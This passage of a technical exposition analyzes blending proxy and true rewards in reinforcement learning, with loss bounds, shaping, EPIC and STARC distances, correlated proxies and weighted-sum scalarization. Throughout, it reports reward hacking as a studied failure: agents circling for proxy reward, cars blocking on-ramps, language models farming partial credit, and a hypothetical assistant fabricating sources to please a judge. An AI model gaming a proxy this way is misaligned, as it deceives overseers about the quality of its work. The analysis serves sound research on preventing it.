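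Large errors can also be harmless, for example when they are potential-based shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and scale to prove a bound on the loss. The bound still contains the factor 1/(1−γ).

### A proxy on a different scale

Many proxies respond to true quality more weakly or more strongly than the true reward does. Write P = cR + e, where c is the strength of the response. The blend is then (1−w+wc)R + we. Dividing by the coefficient of R, as long as it is positive, gives

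R + [w/((1−w) + wc)]e.

The bracket is the effective weight on the error, and it replaces w in the error bound. At w = 0.5, the effective weight is 0.5 if c = 1 and 0.91 if c = 0.1. A judge with c = 0.1 scores a good report only slightly higher than a bad one, so its errors count for nearly twice the nominal weight. With c = 2, the effective weight falls to 0.33.

If c = 0, the whole proxy counts as error, the effective weight is λ, and the bound reduces to the range bound. The derivation holds for any c that keeps the coefficient of R positive, so a designer can try several values and use the smallest bound.

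A negative c means the proxy tends to fall as the true reward rises. The coefficient of R reaches zero at w = 1/(1−c), which is one half when c = −1. At larger w the coefficient is negative, so the blend penalizes true reward.

### When a small weight costs nothing

In the racing game, A remains optimal until λ = 1/3, so smaller weights lose no true reward. The loss bound leads to a general condition of this kind. Let Δ be the smallest true return that any deterministic policy loses, leaving aside those that lose nothing. Let G be the largest proxy return that any policy can gain over the true-optimal policy. If

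λ < Δ/G,

the loss is zero. To see why, recall that some deterministic policy is always blend-optimal. By the loss bound, it loses at most λG, which is less than Δ. But a deterministic policy loses either nothing or at least Δ, so this one loses nothing. (If several deterministic policies tie for blend-optimal, each of them loses nothing, and neither do their mixtures.)

In the racing game, Δ is 2, from B, and G is 10, from C, so the condition guarantees zero loss for λ below 0.2, although the true limit is 1/3. The condition is stricter than necessary because it combines the smallest loss with the largest gain, which here come from different policies.

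With only two choices, the threshold can be exact. Wu and colleagues give a one-step example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), and the other gives neither. The agent switches actions at a coefficient of 1/1.39, or 0.72, which is exactly where the condition no longer guarantees zero loss.

The gap must be measured between deterministic policies because randomized ones can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. An agent that plays B once in a million episodes and A otherwise loses only two millionths of a point on average. Wu and colleagues' version uses a gap between single actions. It assumes that in every state the best action's expected true return is at least Δ higher than the next best action's, given optimal behavior afterwards. The same actions then remain best in every state if the coefficient times the largest penalty,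 divided by 1−γ, is less than Δ.

Designers can rarely use either condition, because they don't know the gap. To compute it, they would have to know the best policy and its closest competitor, and if they knew the best policy, they would not need to train one. Estimating the gap from grades takes a lot of expert time. Suppose two versions of the assistant each pass about half the time and differ by one percentage point. Estimating that difference with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 20,000 expert grades per version. At half an hour per report, that is 10,000 hours of expert time per version.

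The gap between the best and second-best action may also be tiny, particularly when the true reward is sparse within an episode. A wrong move far from the goal often just delays reaching it, and a short delay reduces the discounted return only slightly. In an example in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), with γ = 0.95, the gap is about 0.0024 when only reaching the goal is rewarded, and about 0.0485, twenty times larger, when each step carries a penalty instead. For a proxy between 0 and 1, the single-action condition would guarantee zero loss only for λ below 0.0024 × 0.05 = 0.00012 under the goal reward, and below 0.0485 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0024 under the step penalty.

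A tiny threshold isn't necessarily alarming, because crossing it may reduce true reward only slightly, as with the policy at (9.99, 5) in the racing game. For choosing a weight, λg is more informative than the threshold because it measures the size of the loss, not just whether there is one.

### Long horizons can make small weights expensive

The factor 1/(1−γ) from the worst-case analysis also appears in a very simple task. An agent stands next to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a true reward of 1 and ends the episode. Until then, the proxy gives 0.1 per step, perhaps because a judge rates the agent's actions as sensible.

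If the agent finishes at once, its blended return is 1. If it circles forever, its true return is 0 and its proxy return is 0.1/(1−γ). Circling is therefore better once

λ > (1−γ) × 1/0.1.

| Discount factor γ | Proxy return from circling | λ above which circling wins | The same as w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

At each threshold, the loss equals the bound. With γ = 0.99, for example, the agent loses 1 point of true return, and λg is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The loss also appears all at once. The blended return from waiting n steps and then finishing is γⁿ times the value of finishing at once plus 1−γⁿ times the value of circling forever. This weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so the optimizer finishes immediately or never, except at the threshold, where every delay is equally good.

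One step of delay gives the same threshold. The agent gains 0.1λ in proxy reward and loses 1−γ because the goal reward arrives one step later. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this loss a length tax. In a language-model agent that works in turns, inserting a turn that changes nothing reduces the return credited to earlier turns by 1−γ times the discounted reward still to come. The reduction is 5% of that reward at γ = 0.95 and zero at γ = 1. A lower γ makes circling less attractive, but discounting also led the models in *ProCredit* to take fewer turns, and they lost accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks.

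Nearly all language-model training uses γ = 1, so delay alone doesn't reduce the model's return, and only a limit on the number of steps stops it from collecting proxy reward indefinitely. In the goal task, an exact optimizer with a limit of 100 steps would finish on the last one and lose no undiscounted true reward. A learner that misjudged the limit and ran out of steps would lose all of it. When useful work also takes steps, even an exact optimizer faces a trade-off, because steps used to raise the judge's score can't be used for the task.

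*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports something similar in a model trained to edit videos. The process reward favored visual inspection, reasoning and reflection. When its weight was fixed, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward declined after update 30, and the model ended with lower scores on most types of task than a model trained on the outcome reward alone. The paper suggests that the model overused the rewarded behaviors and exhausted its interaction budget.

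*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a purely textual version, in which models "farm" a dense reward by repeating early logical steps that earn partial credit. Its remedy subtracts 0.3 points when a model loops without reaching the exact answer. It also replaces the process score with a base reward of 1 when the answer is exact, so the repeated steps add nothing to a correct solution.

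A more general remedy is to limit the total that a per-step reward can contribute. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) multiplied the environment's reward by 1−γ, with γ = 0.996, because that reward could accumulate over many steps and outweigh a penalty for side effects. In the goal task, multiplying the proxy by 1−γ reduces the return from circling to 0.1λ, so circling wins only above λ = 10, whatever the discount factor. Averaging the judge's twenty scores instead of adding them has the same purpose. The drawback is weaker guidance at each step. At γ = 0.99, the proxy's 0.1 becomes 0.001.

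Accumulated proxy reward is harmful only when success stops the agent from collecting more of it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyzes a task in which the agent must reproduce a sequence of tokens. It proves that adding a nonnegative exploration bonus, at any λ, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The two rewards never conflict because an agent that gets more tokens right collects every bonus that a less successful agent collects, and possibly more. (If the agent is rewarded only for a complete sequence of k tokens, the proof also requires γ to exceed (k−1)/k.) It is therefore useful for a designer to check whether a successful episode would contain more or less proxy reward than a failed one.

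Subtracting a constant from the proxy can reverse the incentive. If the goal task's proxy were 0 per step instead of 0.1, circling would earn nothing. A proxy of −0.1 per step would favor finishing early. But if the agent can also end the episode by giving up, a negative proxy may encourage it to do so.

### A test for two training runs

A blended run may end with less true reward than a run at weight zero because the blend favors a policy with less true reward, or because training failed to find a good policy for the blend. Gleave and colleagues raise the same difficulty about learned rewards, where a poor policy can result from a bad reward or from failed optimization. If the loss of true reward exceeds the loss bound, training must have missed the best policy for the blend, but a loss within the bound could have either cause.

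Let L be the true return lost by moving from the zero-weight run to the blended run, and g the proxy return gained. If

L > λg,

the zero-weight policy has a higher return under R + λP than the policy trained on R + λP. The blended run therefore missed its own optimum, by at least L − λg, and the biased objective alone cannot explain the loss. The zero-weight run need not be optimal for this test. It is enough that the blended run could have produced the same policy, which holds if both use the same network.

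Suppose the assistant's zero-weight run reaches an expert grade of 0.70 and a judge score of 0.60, and the blended run uses λ = 2. Here are four invented outcomes.

| Blended run (expert, judge) | True return lost, L | λ × proxy return gained | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.50 | The objective could explain the loss |
| 0.40, 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | The blended run missed its optimum by at least 0.10 |
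| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.10 | The blended run missed its optimum by at least 0.25 |
| 0.75, 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.40 | The zero-weight run missed its optimum by at least 0.05 |

In the first row, the test is inconclusive. The blended policy beats the zero-weight policy on the blend, but a third policy might beat both. In the second row, training certainly failed to reach the blend's optimum, but more training might not restore the true reward. For example, if the optimum had an expert grade of 0.30 and a judge score of 0.95, better optimization would lower the expert's grades.

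The last row covers the reverse case, in which a policy earns more true return than the zero-weight run. The zero-weight run must then have missed its own optimum. An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows this pattern: after two million training steps, agents with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 reached the goal in 98% of episodes, compared with 90.5% for agents without the penalty. If the difference is real, the agents without the penalty had not found the best policy for their own reward. However, these are averages over three runs per condition with no measure of uncertainty, and the researchers call the comparison descriptive.

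The test depends on measuring the returns as training defined them. Both runs need the same tasks and discount factor, and λ must be the effective multiplier after any normalization and any zeros for missing grades. If the training objective contained another term, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the comparison must include it too. With a hundred pass-or-fail grades per run and pass rates near one half, L is uncertain by about 0.14 either way, so the shortfall of 0.10 in the second row would not be convincing.

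The comparison can also use two checkpoints of a single run instead of two runs. For the video-editing model, these are update 30 and a later update. If λ times the rise in process reward exceeds the fall in outcome reward, training was still increasing the weighted sum, and the fixed weight was rewarding the decline in outcome reward. If not, the later model was worse even on its own training objective. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* offers separate evidence against the fixed weight. When the researchers reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, the average score on the first three task types was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from training on the outcome alone.

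## Which proxy errors do harm, and how can they be measured?

Some proxy errors cost no true reward at any weight, however large they are. The best-known kind is potential-based shaping. A designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A shaping term has the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a potential to each state. With γ = 1, the agent gains any potential a step adds and loses any it removes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F to a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A multiple wF has the same form, with potential wΦ. So if the proxy error e = P − R is a shaping term, the blend R + w·e has the same optimal policies as R at every weight w.

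The proof adds up the shaping terms over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)].

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions don't affect Φ(s₀). The other term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. The shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies and the size of every loss.

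If the episode ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) can depend on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse final state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, fixes this. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

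Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward changes the optimal policy for some combination of true reward and transition probabilities. Other errors may still be harmless in a particular task, for example because the weight is below the first breakpoint, but a designer needs to know something about the task to be sure of that. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that certain kinds of partial knowledge about the transitions don't enlarge the safe class.

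### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal and lost none on the way back.

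Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. Each move has a true reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the proxy gives 3 for every move toward the goal. Moving forward and back then loses 2 points of true reward and earns 3 points of proxy reward, so repeating it keeps increasing the weighted sum once λ exceeds 2/3 (w = 0.4). If the proxy also subtracts 3 for every move away, it becomes a shaping term whose potential rises by 3 per position toward the goal. Moving forward and back then earns no net proxy reward and still loses 2 points of true reward, whatever the weight.

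The research assistant's designer could use the automatic judge in the same way, by scoring the draft after every step and giving the assistant the change in score as a reward. Suppose the judge gives an empty draft 0, an outline 0.2, a half-written report 0.5 and a finished one 0.9. With γ = 1, the assistant receives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and then −0.9 when it submits the report. These rewards add up to zero, as they would for a padded report that the judge scored at 0.95. The judge's bias therefore cannot change which policy is optimal.

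The drawback of this protection is that the judge's scores contain no lasting information about which finished report is better. Shaping can supply frequent rewards when the true reward arrives only at the end, although *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a useful potential takes careful design and knowledge of the task. Shaping can't replace missing grades, because every report earns the same shaped return in an episode that the expert never grades.

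### Why the size of an error misleads

If the proxy P is 10 times the true reward R, the error is 9R. The error bound, which uses the spread of 9R, would allow a large loss even though the proxy ranks every policy correctly. A large error can also be harmless if it averages out. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, and the proxy overrates one by 5 points and underrates the other by 5. The action's expected reward is unchanged, and so is every policy's expected return. *STARC* calls this S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between possible next states without changing the average.

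Small errors can be serious when the true reward varies little between policies. If all the policies the assistant could learn earn expert grades between 0.70 and 0.72, an error of 0.03 can make the worst policy look like the best. *STARC* gives an extreme example in which the rewards εR and −εR are almost equal for a tiny ε but rank all policies in opposite orders. The bound based on the largest error still holds here because it limits the absolute loss, which is small even though it is large relative to what the designer could have gained.

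Skalse and Abate proved that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution, multiplication by a positive constant, or a combination of these. These are the only harmless differences, so a useful measure of error should ignore them and respond to all others.

### EPIC

The distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes shaping from both rewards. Let S and S′ be states and A an action, drawn independently from fixed distributions. The canonical version of R is

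C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Substituting a shaping term F for R shows why this works. If m is the average potential, the three terms in the expectation become γ(γm − Φ(s′)), −(γm − Φ(s)) and −γ(γm − m). They add up to Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), which is −F, so C(F) = 0. Because C is linear, R and R + F have the same canonical version.

The next step is to draw many transitions from a chosen coverage distribution and compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The EPIC distance is

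D = √((1−ρ)/2).

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so the distance does too.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for a second reward has a true-reward loss of at most

16K‖R‖₂D/(1−γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. The constant K describes how well the coverage distribution matches the two optimal policies. For every transition, K times its coverage probability must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time. With uniform coverage, K = |S|²|A| is always enough. For 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, this makes the factor in front of ‖R‖₂D about 1.3 million. The theorem guarantees that the loss vanishes as the distance does, but with such a factor it says little about a distance of 0.1.

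EPIC does not use the transition probabilities, so it can reveal errors that have no effect in the training environment. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but a learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst choice. Comparing the rewards directly exposes the error before this happens.

### STARC

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) criticizes EPIC on two main grounds. First, EPIC bounds the loss relative to ‖R‖₂, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies have almost the same true return, for example because R contains a large shaping term. The bound then does not rule out losing the entire difference in true return between those policies. Second, EPIC can report a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies identically, so a large distance does not necessarily mean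 that the proxy is harmful.

A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Canonicalize each reward, which means replacing it with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Normalize the result by dividing it by its size, so that positive scaling no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalized rewards.

For the first step, one can choose any fixed policy π and compute

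c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return from s under π and S′ is the random next state. This is how much better it is to take action a once, and then follow π, than to follow π from the start. Shaping lowers both parts by Φ(s), which cancels, and S′-redistribution disappears in the average over next states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a different representative, the one with the smallest sum of squares. They scale it to length 1 and halve the distance between the results, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

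*STARC* proves bounds in both directions. Let B be the blend, or any other reward used in training, and let d be its STARC distance from R. Write range for the difference between the highest and lowest achievable true returns. If B rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≤ U × range × d.

There are also always two policies, again with π₂ rated at least as highly by B, for which

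J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≥ u × range × d.

The positive constants U and u depend on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the rewards. The upper bound holds for any two policies, so it also applies to a learner that improves its blended return without reaching the optimum. The lower bound concerns only the worst pair of policies, so a large distance does not imply that the blend-optimal policy loses any true reward. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

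The bounds can be explained geometrically. Each reward defines a direction across the polytope of expected visit counts. STARC distances behave like the angle between two rewards' directions after removing the components that cannot affect how the rewards rank policies.

Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can bound the loss from below in every environment. For instance, if actions have no effect on the next state, all policies may earn the same return however different the rewards are. *STARC* avoids this problem by defining a separate distance for each environment. It is therefore suited to assessing a blend in the environment where the agent will act, while EPIC can compare rewards when that environment is unknown.

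In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss of optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The choice of norm also mattered, since a variant that kept EPIC's canonical rewards but used different norms had a correlation of only 0.052.

Estimates in larger problems are less reliable. For a simulated robot arm, *STARC* estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90, although the real distance is 0. It estimated the distance between the true reward and its negation as 1.71, although exact opposites are 2 apart. The estimates ranked the test rewards correctly, but sampling noise made their sizes hard to interpret.

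### The harmful part of a blend

Because canonicalization is linear,

c(R + we) = c(R) + w·c(e).

The term c(e) is what remains of the error after removing shaping and S′-redistribution. If it is zero, the error is harmless at every weight. Otherwise its contribution before normalization is proportional to w. (Any part of c(e) that is a positive multiple of c(R) merely rescales the true reward and is harmless too.)

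In a small example with the research assistant's three policies, where we again treat each report as a single step, canonicalizing only subtracts the average over the three policies. The expert's grades for careful research, padded research and the starting policy become 0.23, 0.03 and −0.27, and the judge's errors become −0.22, 0.23 and −0.02. The table uses Skalse and Abate's version of the distance.

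| Proxy weight w | STARC distance from R | Loss of the blend-optimal policy | Largest loss for any two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The last column shows the most true return a learner could lose by moving from one policy, or mixture of policies, to another that scores at least as high under the blend. This maximum loss roughly follows the distance, as the two bounds imply. The true return lost by choosing the blend-optimal policy doesn't follow the distance, because it changes only at breakpoints. At w = 0.25, careful research is optimal under the blend, but a learner that starts from a mixture of careful research and starting-policy reports could still lose 0.10 by moving to padded research.

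Normalization makes the distance a nonlinear function of w. If the proxy is exactly −R, the harmful part of the blend grows steadily with w. The distance, however, jumps from 0 to 1 at w = 0.5, where the blend starts to penalize true reward.

Computing these distances requires the true reward on many transitions, including some that no sensible policy would make. This is slow when an expert needs half an hour for each value. Gleave and colleagues suggest doing this work once, to learn a more accurate substitute for R. If the substitute is within ε of R by EPIC distance, any proxy's distance from R is at most ε more than its distance from the substitute, but the designer still has to establish ε.

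### Correlation under a base policy

A simpler measure is how closely the two rewards agree on behavior that the designer can already observe. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They call P an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with R over the states and actions that the base policy visits is r > 0. They call such a proxy hackable if some proxy-optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy. An r-correlated proxy can still cause a large loss of true reward.

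Their main theorem limits the damage in terms of how far the new policy has moved. Let the gains be the new policy's returns minus the base policy's, multiplied by 1−γ, and let σ_R and σ_P be the rewards' standard deviations under the base policy. Then

true gain/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ_P − √((1−r²)χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the new policy's visit frequency divided by the base policy's. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If the new policy spends all its time on something the base policy does 1% of the time, the ratio is 100 and χ² is 99. If the new policy does anything the base policy never does, the theorem gives no guarantee.

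By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy gain is at most √χ² in units of σ_P. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1−r²) of this maximum. At r = 0.3 the fraction is 95%, which leaves almost no room for changes to the policy that don't raise the proxy.

A blend that contains the true reward has a higher correlation with it. Suppose R and P both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The covariance of the blend with R is (1−w) + wr, and its variance is (1−w)² + w² + 2w(1−w)r. Dividing the covariance by the blend's standard deviation gives its correlation with R:

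[(1−w) + wr] / √((1−w)² + w² + 2w(1−w)r).

For a proxy with r = 0.3, this gives the following values.

| Proxy weight w | Blend's correlation with R | Share of the largest possible gain needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 95% |

At low proxy weights, the blend correlates highly with R mostly because it contains R itself. At equal weights, even a proxy that is pure noise gives a blend with a correlation of 0.71, so the blend's correlation is poor evidence that the proxy is good.

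A low correlation can be equally misleading. Correlation compares rewards step by step, so a large shaping term can bring r close to zero without changing the optimal policy. Computing r from canonical rewards, standardized over EPIC's coverage distribution, solves this problem. The same formula then gives the blend's EPIC distance from R. For r = 0.3, this distance is 0.31 at w = 0.5 and 0.50 at w = 0.8.

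### When the policy moves

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments in which the proxy and true rewards were correlated under the base policy. In a traffic simulation, the true reward penalized total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward below the base policy's in all five environments.

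| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | True reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not trained |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

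The fourth column shows the effect of penalizing √χ², as the theorem suggests. The penalty prevented the collapse everywhere, but these are results for the best penalty coefficient, and a designer would need true-reward measurements to find it. (In the grid, the penalized proxy beat training on the true reward, so the latter must have missed its optimum.)

The penalty applies to how often the policy visits each state and action, because small changes in individual actions can accumulate. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the base policy's, yet it moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing only changes in the choice of actions did not improve on the base policy in that simulation.

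We still need to watch for such movement when some true reward is mixed in. Suppose the assistant's base policy produces three kinds of report (the numbers are again invented).

| Report | Share of base policy's reports | Expert grade | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Careful | 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fabricated sources | 1% | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the expert's grades. A policy that always fabricates sources nevertheless maximizes the judge's score, and the average expert grade falls from 0.50 to 0.10. This fall of 0.40 is within the theorem's bound, which is 0.41 when χ² is 99.

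A blend with w = 0.75 on these raw scores has a correlation of 0.96 with the expert's grades under the base policy, but its optimal policy still fabricates sources in every report. The optimal policy switches from careful reports to fabricated ones at λ = 0.7/0.25 = 2.8, or w = 0.74. This switching point depends only on the grades and scores of the two kinds of report, while the correlation depends mainly on the 99% of reports that the optimized policy would no longer write.

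A sample of expert grades may not reveal the problem either. If the expert grades a hundred reports from the base policy, there is a 37% chance that none has fabricated sources. The sample would then contain only ordinary and careful reports, and the measured correlation between judge and expert would be exactly 1.

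## Which results on multi-objective reinforcement learning apply here?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies agents that receive several rewards and must trade off their returns. Maximizing a weighted sum of these returns is called linear scalarization. Researchers have proved which policies a weighted sum can select, and they often criticize it for missing some good compromises. Most of that criticism doesn't apply to a designer who values only the true reward, because they don't want a compromise.

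### What a weighted sum can select

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both returns and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the returns of all such policies form the Pareto front. In the racing game, policy A finishes directly (10, 0), B collects checkpoints and then finishes (8, 6), and C circles forever (0, 10). The front consists of the line segments from A to B and from B to C.

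A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other policy beats it on both returns. Policy A would be only weakly Pareto-optimal if the game also had the second direct road, at (10, 2).

A convex coverage set is a set of policies that includes at least one blend-optimal policy for every weight. A, B and C form such a set. It doesn't need to include their mixtures, because whenever a mixture is blend-optimal, so are the policies in it.

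Qiu and colleagues show that any policy that maximizes a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal. They also prove the converse for randomized policies, that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some such sum. If weights of zero are also allowed, the maximizers are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for discounted problems, but they do not guarantee that both weights are positive. They note that many researchers had thought weighted sums could not find every Pareto-optimal policy, because they believed the set of achievable returns was irregularly shaped.

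*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that any policy maximizing a weighted sum of returns with strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal, whatever set of policies the agent can choose from. It also shows that if the achievable returns form a polytope (here, a polygon), every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes such a sum for some strictly positive weights.

The proof of the second statement uses linear programming to find the weights. For example, policy A is the only achievable point with a true return of at least 10 and a proxy return of at least 0, so it maximizes J_R + J_P under those two limits. Each limit has a multiplier, which is how fast the best sum rises as the limit is relaxed. Lowering the first limit from 10 to 9 allows the point (9, 3) and raises the sum from 10 to 12, so its multiplier is 2. Lowering the second limit doesn't raise the sum, so its multiplier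 is 0. Adding these multipliers to the original weights of 1 gives weights of 3 and 1, or λ = 1/3, and A is optimal there. Multipliers can't be negative, so the resulting weights are always positive.

When the achievable returns form a polygon, a small enough positive proxy weight loses no true reward, because the sides are straight. This would not hold if the returns filled a quarter of a disk with radius 10. The point (10, 0) would be Pareto-optimal, but any proxy weight λ > 0 would select a point farther along the arc. The true-reward loss would be 10 × (1 − 1/√(1+λ²)), or about 0.05 at λ = 0.1.

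The theorems also assume that both rewards come from the same environment. A designer might instead measure the proxy in a simulator and the true reward in the real world, where the same actions have different effects. In Grand-Clément's example with two such environments, a policy that always repeats the first environment's best action earns returns of (1, 0), while one that changes its action after the first step earns (1, 2). When the environments differ, even maximizing an equally weighted sum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently.

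### A compromise that no weight selects

If the agent can use only deterministic policies, a weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal ones. Suppose the racing game has a third road, which winds past many checkpoints and reaches the finish late. Policy D takes this road and has returns of (4.5, 7.5). None of the other three policies dominates it, because A and B have lower proxy returns and C has a lower true return. Yet no weight selects D:

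- D beats B only if 4.5 + 7.5λ > 8 + 6λ, which requires λ > 2.33.
- D beats C only if 4.5 + 7.5λ > 10λ, which requires λ < 1.8.

D comes closest at λ = 2, where it scores 19.5 and B and C both score 20.

This doesn't contradict the theorem for randomized policies, because D lies just below the line from B to C. An agent that plays B in 58% of episodes and C in the rest has expected returns of (4.64, 7.68), both higher than D's.

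A designer may still prefer D because it finishes every race, while the mixture fails to finish 42% of them. Grand-Clément also points out that randomized policies can be hard to explain to practitioners, for example in healthcare.

If reliability matters this much, the true reward should include it. Suppose an unfinished race reduced the true return by 5 points. C's returns would become (−5, 10), and D would be blend-optimal for λ between 2.33 and 3.8. Some language-model developers similarly give the process reward only when the outcome is right. An ordinary learner can optimize such a reward because it is calculated separately for each episode.

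### Why weights give poor control

Even when a weighted sum can select every Pareto-optimal policy, it may be difficult to obtain a particular one. Suppose a designer wants the point (9, 3), halfway between A and B. It is optimal only at the breakpoint λ = 1/3, where every other mixture of A and B is equally good, so training could produce any of them instead. Lu and colleagues say that nobody can set such a weight in practice, because a tiny error in it selects a corner, which here is A or B.

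If the designer has already trained A and B, it is easier to choose between them at random before each episode. Playing A with probability p gives a true return of 8 + 2p, so the designer can get any true return between 8 and 10 without adjusting λ.

Jumps between corners also make it harder to train a neural network that takes the weight as an input and must learn a good policy for every weight. Lu and colleagues add a bonus for random behavior, equal to α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. This rounds the corners of the front, so the best returns change continuously with the weight. On four simulated robots, their method outperformed earlier methods based on weighted sums and gave more consistent results between runs. But the bonus also changes the problem, and on one robot the largest of four values of α lowered final performance. Rounding the corners also removes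 the range of small proxy weights that lose no true reward.

Despite these problems, a weighted sum has the practical advantage of being an ordinary reward. With an ordinary reward, a learner can improve a policy by changing its action in one state at a time, but this may not work when both returns must rise together. Lu and colleagues give an example with two states that the agent visits equally often in the long run, whatever it does. Choosing the first action instead of the second changes the two rewards by (−4, +4) in one state and by (+5, −1) in the other. Either change alone lowers one return, but if both states count equally, making both changes raises both returns, by amounts proportional to (1, 3). Under any weighted sum, at least one of the changes is an improvement, so the learner can proceed one state at a time.

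### Tchebycheff scalarization

Tchebycheff scalarization can select D. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best achievable true return with the best achievable proxy return, even though no single policy may achieve both. In the racing game this point is (10, 10). The designer chooses preferences v_R and v_P that add up to 1, and the agent minimizes the larger weighted shortfall:

max{v_R(10 − J_R), v_P(10 − J_P)}.

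| Policy | True shortfall | Proxy shortfall | Score with preferences 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with preferences 0.3125 and 0.6875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 6.88 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 |
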